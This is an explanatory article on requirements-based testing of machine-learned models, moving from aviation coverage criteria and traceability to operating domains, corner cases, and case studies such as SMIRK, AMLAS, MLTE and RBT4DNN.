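# Requirements-based testing of AI models: expert scenarios, corner cases and acceptable performance

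## What is requirements-based testing, and why do learned models resist it?

In requirements-based testing, engineers derive every software test from a requirement, which is a written statement of what the system must do and under what conditions. Testers choose inputs that meet those conditions, run the system, and compare its output with the required behaviour. The practice is standard for software whose failure can kill people, especially aircraft software, and aviation regulators expect a recorded link from each test to its requirement.

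The obvious alternative to requirements-based testing is to write tests from the code until every part of it has run. *Meeting the Requirements and Living Up to Expectations* (Winbladh, Alspaugh and colleagues, 2007) points out that such tests can find faults in the code and still miss behaviour that is plausible but wrong according to the requirements.

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a programmer. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Requirements-based testing was developed for ordinary programs, and several of the assumptions it relies on do not hold for learned models. These assumptions are easiest to see in a system small enough to test on paper.

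### The method on a small example

Take this requirement for a cockpit warning:

R1. The alarm shall sound when altitude is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up.

The condition after "when" is the precondition, and the alarm sounding is the postcondition. A tester soon notices that an alarm that sounds all day satisfies R1. So the engineers add R2, which requires the alarm to stay silent at 500 feet or above and whenever the gear is down. According to Winbladh and colleagues, one of the method's major benefits is that it exposes badly worded requirements before anyone has built on them.

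Next the tester divides the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the program should treat alike. Altitude has two classes (below 500 feet, and 500 or above) and so does the gear (up or down), which makes four combinations. One test can represent a whole class. If the alarm sounds at 300 feet with the gear up, the tester can expect it to sound at 310 too. But a programmer can easily write "at or below" instead of "below", so the tester adds boundary values on either side of the 500-foot limit. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) lists both techniques as common ones.

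These are all normal tests. Robustness tests feed the system inputs it should never receive. Suppose the altimeter reports whole feet from 0 to 50,000. Neither R1 nor R2 specifies what should happen at minus 40 feet, or when the altimeter sends nothing, so someone has to write R3: on an invalid altitude reading, the system shall light a fault lamp.

| Test | Altitude (feet) | Gear | Expected result | Reason for the test | Traces to |
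|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 300 | up | alarm | typical value | R1 |
| T2 | 300 | down | silence | typical value | R2 |
| T3 | 2,000 | up | silence | typical value | R2 |
| T4 | 2,000 | down | silence | typical value | R2 |
| T5 | 499 | up | alarm | just under the boundary | R1 |
| T6 | 500 | up | silence | on the boundary | R2 |
| T7 | 0 | up | alarm | lowest valid reading | R1 |
| T8 | −40 | up | fault lamp | out of range | R3 |
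| T9 | no reading | up | fault lamp | missing input | R3 |

The last column is the traceability record, which can be followed from requirement to test or from test to requirement. If the designers later raise the threshold to 600 feet, they can follow the links from R1 and R2 to the tests that need review, including T6, whose expected result would now be wrong.

The fourth column depends on an oracle, which decides whether an output passes. Winbladh and colleagues describe an oracle as an expected output plus a procedure for comparing it with the actual one. The oracle assumption is their term for the belief that a tester can tell correct output from incorrect output. The assumption holds for the alarm, since anyone can read the right answer off the requirements. But even in ordinary software, human testers are frequently unsure whether an output is correct, and they have to repeat their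 judgment at every run.

### How aviation checks that the tests were thorough

A flight-control program can have thousands of requirements, too many for anyone to judge by impression whether the tests are thorough, as they might with nine tests for an alarm. Aviation therefore has a second check. DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Testers first confirm that every requirement has tests, which they write without looking at the structure of the code. The second check comes afterwards, when they measure which parts of the code those tests exercised.

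If part of the code never ran during testing, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. For example, a leftover maintenance switch might silence the alarm. No test drawn from R1 to R3 would exercise that switch, but the coverage record would show that its line of code never ran.

NASA (2001) explained the measures in a tutorial written for DO-178B, the standard's predecessor. Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. If the alarm code is a single "if" that switches the alarm on, T1 alone achieves this, but T1 would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage means that each decision has been both true and false. T1 and T4 together achieve this, but both would still pass with the mistaken "or".

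Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The outcome changes between T1 and T2, which differ only in the gear, and between T1 and T3, which differ only in which side of 500 feet the aircraft is on. With the mistaken "or", T2 sets off the alarm and fails. MC/DC generally takes at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. DO-178B required statement coverage for levels A to C, decision coverage for A and B, and MC/DC for level A only. MC/DC does not replace boundary tests, because code that mistakenly used "at or below 500" would pass T1 to T4 and fail only T6.

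On a neural network all of this machinery runs and yields almost no information. The code of a typical network is a short routine that multiplies the input by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. The same lines execute for an empty road and for a road with a child on it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a finding that one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. What distinguishes the child from the empty road sits in the weights, and no line of code corresponds to it. (Substitutes that count activated neurons in place of lines do exist.)

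Traceability is also lost. A programmer can point to the comparison that implements R1, but a training algorithm sets the weights automatically, and nobody can match a given weight to a given requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues found a workaround for level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. They treat the trained network as a set of detailed, low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at level D. This is a legitimate reading of the rules, but it works because little is required at level D, and it leaves the problem unsolved at more critical levels.

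### Where the method breaks for a learned model

The first difficulty is writing the requirement, because nobody can write down everything a pedestrian detector should do. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with dictionary definitions. A pedestrian is "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" doesn't help, because the dictionary definition of "person" is "human". They acknowledge that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It does the most damage when the concept is far removed from the data, as "human" is from a grid of pixels, and those are the tasks for which people choose machine learning.

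They conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness and completeness as the written part. This conclusion is hard to avoid, but it creates a problem for testing, which is supposed to compare the system with an independent statement of what it should do. Here, part of that statement is the data the system learned from. If wheelchair users are missing from the data, they are also missing from that part of the specification.

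Regulators describe the same gap. In ordinary development, engineers pass requirements down in stages: the aircraft shall warn the crew of an approach with the gear up, so the alarm shall satisfy R1, so the code shall compare altitude with 500. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Engineers can require a learned component to detect runway signs, but they can't break that requirement down further, because below it there are only data and weights. European guidance for such systems is still in draft, and EASA (2026) took comments on the third issue of its concept paper until 12 August.

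One response is to write partial requirements that any correct model must satisfy, rather than try to specify the whole function. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the model shall not accelerate. The postcondition is as easy to check as R1's, since a program only has to confirm that the commanded acceleration is zero or less.

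The precondition is harder to test because "in the same lane" has no definition in terms of the model's input, a colour image of 900 by 256 pixels, or 691,200 numbers. Lane lines may be solid, dashed, double or worn away. The road curves, the light changes, and the vehicle ahead may be any colour and sit anywhere in its lane. For the alarm, the tester could compute the boundary and test at 499 and 500. Without a similar expression for the lane condition, the tester cannot divide the inputs into equivalence classes, find the boundaries between them, or change one condition while holding the others constant.

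Learned models also make it harder to supply a test oracle, a trustworthy way to judge whether an output is correct. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. For most image models, the expected output is a label that a person attached to the picture. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, note that labelling is mostly manual, is not always unambiguous, and sometimes depends on waiting for a complicated real-world process, such as finding out whether a cancer therapy worked. A requirement like the driving one eases the problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the ideal speed and steering angle, only that speeding up is wrong. But the verdict holds only if the image shows a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane. If the vehicle is in the next lane, the test can produce an invalid failure,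 which doesn't reveal a fault in the model.

Equivalence classes rest on a further assumption, that inputs which look alike get treated alike. In the alarm code anyone can see that 300 and 310 feet take the same path. A learned model offers no such view, and Jöckel and colleagues warn that small changes in its input may produce large changes in its output. The property one would want has a name, stability, and EASA defines it in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning:

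‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an input, x′ a slightly altered copy, f the model, and δ and ε small positive numbers. If the two inputs differ by less than δ, the two outputs must differ by less than ε. The alarm breaks this rule because it sounds at 499 feet and is silent at 500. This jump is harmless because the requirement specifies it and the tester knows to check there, but nobody knows in advance where a neural network's output will jump.

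Language models raise the same concern even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of elementary tasks that counts a model as reliable only if it succeeds on repeated runs and on close variants of the same question. Its examples include tasks that people find straightforward but models from several providers fail. A language model can even pass a test and then fail it on the identical input because, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, it usually picks its words by random sampling.

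A failed test is also harder to interpret for a learned model. When T6 fails, the alarm has a fault, and an engineer finds the faulty comparison, corrects it and runs the test again. Requirements on a learned model have to allow for some errors. Jöckel and colleagues show the form such a requirement takes: the model shall detect stop signs correctly with a probability of, say, 91%. One missed stop sign doesn't show that the model violates this requirement, so the tester needs a failure rate over many inputs, together with some level of confidence that the true rate is no worse.

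Jöckel and colleagues also find no equivalent of a fault in a learned model, meaning a defect that an engineer can locate and fix by itself. If the rate is too high, the developers train a new model, and they should then collect new test data as well, in case knowledge of the old set has influenced the training. According to the NASA tutorial, the industry relied on code coverage partly because statistical quality control, which works well for physical devices, did not apply to software. Code coverage no longer works for learned models, and engineers have returned to statistics.

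### Operating conditions, edge cases and corner cases

A failure rate means little without a statement of the conditions under which it holds. The conditions in which a system is meant to work are usually called its operational design domain (ODD). *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that reads airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The team turned its operating conditions into written requirements on the data. The images had to come from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk. The distance to the sign ranged from 10 to 16 metres, and the camera could be up to 2 metres to the side of the sign's centre line. The team tagged the image files so that a written condition such as "foggy weather" can be traced to the images that satisfy it, and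 those images back to the condition. This restores some traceability between requirements and data, but the model's weights remain as opaque as before.

Night is not on the list, so if the system misreads a sign at midnight, the failure is invalid in the same sense as before, because the input lay outside the ODD. EASA adds that the permitted range of one condition may depend on another. Among the listed airports, for example, snow is ordinary in Boston but almost unheard of in San Diego. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the ODD of a learned component step by step from a description of how people will operate the whole system, what conditions it will meet and how its functions are divided among components.

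Within an ODD, a scenario is a described situation, often with several steps. EASA defines it as a sequence of actions, in a given environment, that follows a triggering event and aims to complete a task. In one possible scenario for the sign reader, an aircraft taxis toward a runway in fog, a holding-position sign comes into view, the controller has not cleared the aircraft to cross, and the system must alert the crew.

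An edge case lies at the extreme of a single condition, like a sign exactly 16 metres away on a clear afternoon. A corner case is an unusual situation in which the system may fail, and it often combines conditions that are each ordinary. For example, fog and dusk are routine, and a camera 1.5 metres off the centre line is well within limits, but the network may have seen hardly any images that combine all three with a sign 15 metres away. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

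### What average accuracy leaves out

Most machine-learning developers do not test against requirements. They set aside part of their data before training, run the finished model on this held-out test set, and report the share of correct answers. The procedure is easy to run and guards against models that have only memorised their training examples. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) that it also draws attention away from corner cases. Every example counts equally, so rare situations barely affect the score. Every error counts equally too, so misclassifying a can in the street lowers a self-driving car's score as much as misclassifying a pedestrian.

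Suppose a held-out set has 10,000 road images, of which 50 show a person in a wheelchair. A model that misses all 50 and gets everything else right scores 99.5%. The same model scores zero on a requirement about wheelchair users, because that requirement is tested only on images that meet its precondition.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues go further and argue that this style of testing discourages developers from looking for such failures, though they do not measure this effect. Jöckel and colleagues describe habits consistent with this claim. Test reports commonly give an overall figure without indicating which cases failed, and developers often do not list the factors that might matter, so a test set can end up with too few snow-covered signs, or none.

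Still, if the held-out set is a fair sample of the situations the model will meet, its score estimates how often the model will be right in use. A requirements-based test, such as fifty chosen images of wheelchair users, cannot give this estimate because the tester decided how many images to include. The test also exists only because somebody thought of wheelchair users and wrote the requirement.

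## How do you write a requirement that a learned model can fail?

No test result could contradict the requirement "The detector shall reliably recognise people in wheelchairs", because it doesn't define "reliably". If the model finds 80% of them, one reader will call that reliable and another will not. A requirement that a model can fail has to state which images count, what the tester measures on them, and which results are unacceptable. Engineers write such requirements in several ways, and a bad model can pass each kind for a different reason.

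### A minimum rate in stated conditions

The simplest requirement that a model can fail gives a success rate and the conditions in which it applies. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. Its model must name the flower correctly at least 90% of the time, whichever part of the garden the picture comes from. The tester therefore groups the pictures by garden section and checks that the model reaches 90% in each group.

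Setting a separate limit for each section matters more than the exact percentage, because with a single limit for the whole garden, the average could hide poor results in one section, as it did for wheelchair users in the held-out set. But separate limits only reveal poor results in the groups that the author listed. The succulent section can still reach 90% if the model is poor on one kind of cactus and good on the rest.

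One rate is rarely enough, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would meet any limit on missed pedestrians. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that relying on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their criteria but behave in unintended ways.

### An output that must not change

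An invariance requirement states that the output must stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the input changes. For example, a model that identifies a rose in an image should still identify it when the image is blurred.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues write such requirements as quality attribute scenarios, a format that software architects use to turn a vague wish into something testable. "The system shall be secure", for instance, becomes a statement that in normal operation only registered users get access. The format has six parts, and it forms part of MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), a process and software tool for agreeing on a model's requirements and testing them. Filled in for blur, it looks like this:

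| Part | The scenario | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | a member of the public in any garden section | flower pictures from the garden |
| Stimulus | a slightly blurred picture | copies of the pictures at three levels of blur |
| Environment | normal operation | no special conditions to reproduce |
| Artifact | the flower model | the same model |
| Response | the model names the flower | run the model on sharp and blurred pictures |
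| Response measure | correct as often as on sharp pictures | a Wilcoxon rank-sum test finds no significant difference (p ≤ 0.05 counts as one) |

Filling in the parts makes the author think about how people will use the model. Another scenario for the same app requires the model to run within 512 MB of memory on the garden's cheap loan devices, a limit that no accuracy test would check. Several modelling teams in one organisation adopted MLTE after many of the organisation's models failed during integration, testing and use. Developers and product owners there said that MLTE helped them identify more requirements and catch failures before release, but Brower-Sinning and colleagues give no failure counts from before and after its adoption.

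The requirement in the last row of the table is flawed because a tester could help the model pass by using fewer pictures. A significance test checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference, and with few pictures, chance can explain a large one. If the model gets 45 of 50 sharp pictures right and 40 of 50 blurred ones, its success rate drops from 90% to 80%, but p is about 0.16, so the model passes. With 500 pictures of each kind and the same two rates, it fails. A better requirement would state the largest acceptable drop, say two percentage points, and require enough pictures to rule out a larger one.

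Invariance also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a model that calls every flower a rose is perfectly invariant to blur. Somebody must still decide which features are irrelevant. Another of the garden scenarios requires equal accuracy when a faulty device loses the red, green or blue part of the picture, but no model could meet that requirement if two species differ mainly in colour.

### Outputs that must agree with each other

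Other requirements restrict which outputs a model can give together. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. A tester can check these rules without knowing the correct labels, just as they can apply the RBT4DNN rule against accelerating without knowing the ideal speed, and any violation is certainly an error.

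Researchers trained six video models on this collection. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever level of confidence a user required before a model reported a label. Some of the training labels broke the rules too, by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

Giunchiglia and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine when they trained models to predict a patient's risk of diabetes over periods from one to ten years. A ten-year risk cannot be lower than a five-year risk, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Yet for over 99% of patients, their neural networks predicted a risk that fell at least once as the period lengthened. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, did so for about 20%.

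These rules catch contradictions and miss consistent mistakes. A model that labels every red light green breaks none of them.

### A limit set by human ability

The blur scenario still needs a limit on how much blur the model must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human performance, so a distortion that does not affect people's judgment should not affect the model's either.

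They first needed a scale for distortion, because the same brightness setting can rescue a dark photograph and ruin a bright one. They built it on visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that predicts how good an altered image looks to people compared with the original:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Δᵥ is the amount of visible change. It is 0 when people cannot see the change or when the change improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unreadable.

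About 2,000 people then took part in online trials. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant had to choose between "car" and "not car". Hu and colleagues tested eight distortions, including frost, blur and digital noise. For each distortion they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five people judging each image, and no participant saw two versions of the same picture. They sorted the pairs by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For artificial frost on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that point was 0.84. The requirement follows directly:

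accuracy on frosted images with Δᵥ ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A related requirement covers consistency and needs no correct labels. Up to a Δᵥ of 0.91, where people began to change their answers, the model must keep its original answer as often as it does under the faintest frost. Models can rank differently on the two requirements. The model with the best accuracy under digital noise came fifth of six on consistency.

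Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some lost little accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.57% correct to 99.07% under frost. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, lost more, and the worst of them fell from 99.48% to 94.14%.

The passing rule is also stricter for models than for people. The human limit allows any decline too small for the trial to detect, but a model passes only if there is 95% confidence that its accuracy has not declined at all. A model whose true accuracy stayed the same would pass only about one time in twenty. As with the blur test, stating an acceptable drop would fix this.

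Human limits also need a new trial for each new kind of image. The frost limit, for example, was 0.84 for ImageNet but 0.61 for CIFAR-10. A requirement based on human recognition of single images sets no standard for what to do when heavy frost hides a car, even though the car is still there and a driver who can't see it can slow down.

### From the vehicle to the model

All these forms of requirement apply to a model, but people's safety depends on the whole vehicle. AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case for a learned component, links the model's requirements to the vehicle's. Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system and decide what the learned component must contribute, without assuming a particular technology. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component might have to identify the pedestrians on or near it and locate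 them correctly.

An image model outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the things it detects, rather than positions on a road. The engineers therefore restate the requirement in terms of boxes. For example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Under AMLAS, engineers must always write performance requirements, which set measurable targets, and robustness requirements, which cover variations such as lighting and pose. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check that they still serve the original purpose.

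*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the complete method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. Radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike the training data. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

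The system requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two parts. The "if" part rules out failing to brake for a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The "only if" part rules out ghost braking, or braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

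"Imminent" became a time to collision of less than four seconds. This figure came from an earlier pedestrian-detection system, and the team checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. They then set limits for the model, and a separate company tested it on 208,884 images that had played no part in development:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
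|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Two more requirements limited the position error to 50 cm and set a minimum speed of 10 images per second. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and processing more than 10 images per second would hardly shorten the braking distance.

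The other limits are less well justified. Borg and colleagues adapted most of them from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). The 93% figure comes from an example in AMLAS, whose examples are meant only as clarification. The SMIRK team confirmed by experiment that their system could reach 93%, but this doesn't show that 93% is safe enough.

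The term "accuracy" in the 93% requirement was ambiguous. The team divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, and got 96.1%. Dividing by only the images with a pedestrian gives 99.9%. The term "false positive" also caused confusion within the project. A detection counts as a false positive if the predicted box overlaps the true one too little. This can happen when the model detects a distant child but places the box badly, even though braking for that child would be correct in a real car.

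Still, the model could fail these requirements, and the pedestrian detector did when it ran on its own. It produced twice the permitted number of false detections, mostly because of pyramids and children with inaccurate bounding boxes. The anomaly detector solved this by rejecting every pyramid and cube, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. That was still under the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met all its requirements.

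Their own breakdown by type of pedestrian casts doubt on this. The test images showed three pedestrians: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker, who does not appear in the training data. Each pedestrian walked the same set of routes, so each should account for about a third of the close-range images. On that basis, the system missed the construction worker about 8% of the time within 50 metres, which is over the limit but not visible in the average. A robustness requirement stated that the model shall identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but it set no numerical limit and nobody failed the model on it.

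The full braking system then ran through 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first possible moment in every one but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both runs satisfied the system requirement, which requires SMIRK to brake but not to avoid a collision.

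### Revising the requirement after a failure

Results like these often show that the requirement needs work as well as the model. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, build this into development with a framework called REAL. It starts from a standard relation in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

D is the set of assumptions about the environment, S is what the system does, and R is the requirements. The relation means that the system satisfies the requirements wherever the assumptions hold. A failed test is a possible counterexample, so REAL first checks whether the test situation fits the assumptions. REAL calls the failure "spurious" if the situation lies outside the intended operating conditions, and "valid" if it lies inside them and so reveals a real mismatch between requirement and behaviour. The engineers then group similar failures, look for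 the condition that causes them, and change the system, the requirement or the stated domain.

The team demonstrated this on a simulated braking system that consistently failed to detect children. They tried several repairs:

- A larger detector was more accurate but still braked too late at short range. Bennaceur and colleagues blame its slower processing, which is hard to believe, since the extra 1.6 milliseconds amount to about 2 cm of travel at 50 km/h.
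- Further training on 1,000 images of children cut collisions from 100% to 0% in clear-weather scenarios that had previously failed.
- Further training on 50 hand-labelled failures achieved almost nothing.
- Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs, without any retraining. The paper gives no rate of ghost braking for this change, although braking on weak evidence seems likely to increase it.

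Bennaceur and colleagues also revised the requirements. The new version specifies how poor visibility may get, limits on processing time and confidence, and different degrees of braking for different levels of certainty. This is an improvement on "always detect pedestrians", which covered none of these. They acknowledge that the cycle may never end, because fixing one failure can cause another.

### Keeping a revised requirement honest

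A team that can revise a requirement after every failure can weaken it until nothing fails. In the fog tests, the original system missed every child in 50% fog. Bennaceur and colleagues judged such fog plausible on real roads, so they counted the failures as valid and retrained the model. If they had limited the operating domain to 40% fog, the same collisions would have become invalid failures, and the unchanged model would have passed. REAL has no specific safeguard against weakening requirements in this way. It leaves such decisions to engineers and stakeholders, and no actual stakeholders took part in the evaluation.

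Some narrowing of a requirement is legitimate. AMLAS's example requirement covers people in any pose, while SMIRK's covers only upright ones. Borg and colleagues state openly that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road, so readers can see the choice and disagree with it. The five-frame requirement is more troubling. As written, it allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test applied a limit of 3%, and the full system scored 2.3%. This may be a clerical error, but nothing alongside the two figures explains the difference, so a reader cannot rule out that somebody relaxed the limit.

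A change record would settle such questions. For each revision, it should include the old and new wording, the date, the failures that prompted the change, the reason for it, who approved it, and every earlier test whose verdict changes under the new wording. If failures turn into passes or invalid failures while the model stays the same, the revision has weakened the requirement. The reason for the revision must then be one that would have made sense before the test. For example, a team could justify excluding fog because the vehicle does not operate in it, but not because the model performs badly in it.

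The record should also show what takes over any task the model no longer has to do. Under AMLAS, if the model's requirements leave out part of a safety requirement, engineers must deal with that part elsewhere in the system. So if they remove dense fog from the operating domain, the car needs a new requirement, with its own tests, to recognise dense fog and stop or hand over control. This makes it much less tempting to exclude a difficult condition.

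SMIRK's team followed part of this discipline. They formally inspected the requirements, strengthened them by adding the rules on size and appearance, and logged every resulting change. The developers also had no access to the final test images. But once a team revises a requirement in response to the final test, it needs new images to test the revised version fairly.

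## How do you make test inputs that match a written requirement?

To test the driving rule about a vehicle within 10 metres properly, a tester needs hundreds of different pictures of a road with a vehicle that close. The tester can select these from existing data, render them in a simulator, or generate them with an image model.

### Three sources of test images

Selection is the simplest method. Someone labels the existing images, and a program picks out those that meet the precondition. This works well unless the precondition is rare. Most requirements combine several conditions, and each one leaves fewer images. If three conditions each hold in 10% of images, independently of one another, only one image in a thousand meets all three. A collection of 10,000 images then has about ten suitable ones, and a model that fails on 10% of such images would still pass on all ten about a third of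 the time. The model is also most likely to be weak in these rare situations, because its training data probably contained few examples of them.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to RBT4DNN, used existing images for one rover case and generated images for another. NASA's Mars rovers have sent back many pictures of big rocks, and people have already labelled the rocks, so selecting from those pictures was enough. The team had to generate images for an experimental rover that drives on campus roads, because many of its consecutive video frames looked almost identical and few showed a traffic cone or a pedestrian in its path.

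In a simulator, the tester can place a car 8 metres ahead in the same lane and know that the precondition holds. The tester can also move the car to 9.9 metres and then to 10.1, which allows the kind of boundary tests that work well for the landing-gear alarm. But a simulator contains only what somebody has modelled. SMIRK's test images, for example, had only three pedestrians. A model may also react differently to rendered surfaces than to real ones.

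An image generator can produce as many varied pictures as the tester wants from a written description, without anyone having to model the variety. But the pictures may not match the description. For example, a car that should be within 10 metres may appear at 15 and cause an invalid test failure. RBT4DNN tries to make generated images reliable enough to use as tests.

### From a traffic law to a requirement

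The RBT4DNN team took its driving requirements from Virginia's traffic code. The section behind the 10-metre rule forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is reasonable and prudent, given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. Nobody can check that from one picture, which shows no speeds. So the team wrote a weaker rule that a lawful driver should always satisfy:

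If a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, then the model shall not accelerate.

This is meant as a necessary condition for lawful driving, but it is far from sufficient. A model that holds a steady 100 km/h five metres behind a lorry passes the test. In return, the team gets a rule that a program can check on a single image.

The rule is weaker than the law in most situations, but it is too strict when a queue moves off at a green light and drivers accelerate with the next car only a few metres ahead. A single image doesn't show whether that car is pulling away, so the rule counts some ordinary driving as a failure. An exception would need video or a speed measurement.

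Every RBT4DNN requirement has the same if-then-shall form, and both halves may use only terms from a fixed glossary, combined with "and", "or" and "not". In symbols:

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))

N is the model, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Some terms are shorthand for others. For example, "within 10 metres" means within 4 metres, between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10, because the image labels use those bands. The outputs have a separate glossary, with terms such as "accelerate".

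The term "in the same lane" has no definition in terms of pixels. The glossary avoids this problem by linking the term to example images and letting a generator learn what those images have in common.

### From a requirement to a thousand images

The first step is to label the images that already exist. RBT4DNN's driving data consist of 10,885 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, taken by a forward-facing camera on a simulated car. For each image, existing software builds a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them. One graph might record that the camera car is in lane 1, that lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and that car 17 is in lane 2. A program uses these relations to determine that car 17 is in the lane to the left of the camera car.

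Each label applies to an individual vehicle, which matters for a rule with three conditions. Suppose one car is 6 metres away in the next lane and another is 40 metres ahead in the same lane. The first car meets the "within 10 metres" condition and the second meets the "in the same lane" condition, but neither meets the whole precondition.

The team labelled images of handwritten digits using a program that measured thickness, slant and height. They labelled photographs of faces and animals by asking a vision-language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal has feathers.

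Next, a program keeps only the images that meet the precondition and uses the precondition as each image's caption. The team uses these captioned images to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, a general text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which can work with few images because it trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took about 80 minutes per driving requirement on one graphics processor.

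Each requirement gets its own fine-tuned generator. This takes a lot of work, but a shared generator trained for all the digit requirements produced images that matched the preconditions less often. Two existing test-generation tools also did poorly, as expected of tools not designed to target preconditions.

Finally, the generator produces 1,000 images for the requirement, and the model under test runs on each. For the driving rules, the model is a neural network that turns one image into a steering angle and an acceleration. The postcondition is the oracle, so under the 10-metre rule any positive acceleration is a failure. The team repeated the whole test ten times.

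### What the tests found

The team wrote 23 requirements for four datasets: six for digits, six for faces, seven for driving and four for animals. The main results cover the 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving. Automatic classifiers judged that the generated images matched their preconditions 91.9% of the time. Driving had the lowest match rate, averaging 82.3% and ranging from 65% to 97%.

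Fine-tuning also made the images look more like the original data. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images fell by an average of 75% for digits and driving, compared with FLUX without fine-tuning. For faces labelled by the vision-language model, it fell by only 1.3%, probably because FLUX's original training data already included many faces.

Seventeen of the 19 requirements produced at least one failure. The driving results show how differently such failures can turn out on inspection:

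| If | then the model shall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 m | not accelerate | fewer than 90% of tests passed, and most inspected failures were valid |
| a red or yellow light controls the lane | slow down | a very high rate of valid failures |
| a green light controls the lane and no vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 m | accelerate | 11.3% of tests failed, and every inspected failure was invalid |
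| the car is in an outermost lane, or has a vehicle close beside it (four requirements) | not steer towards that side | at most 0.3% of tests failed |

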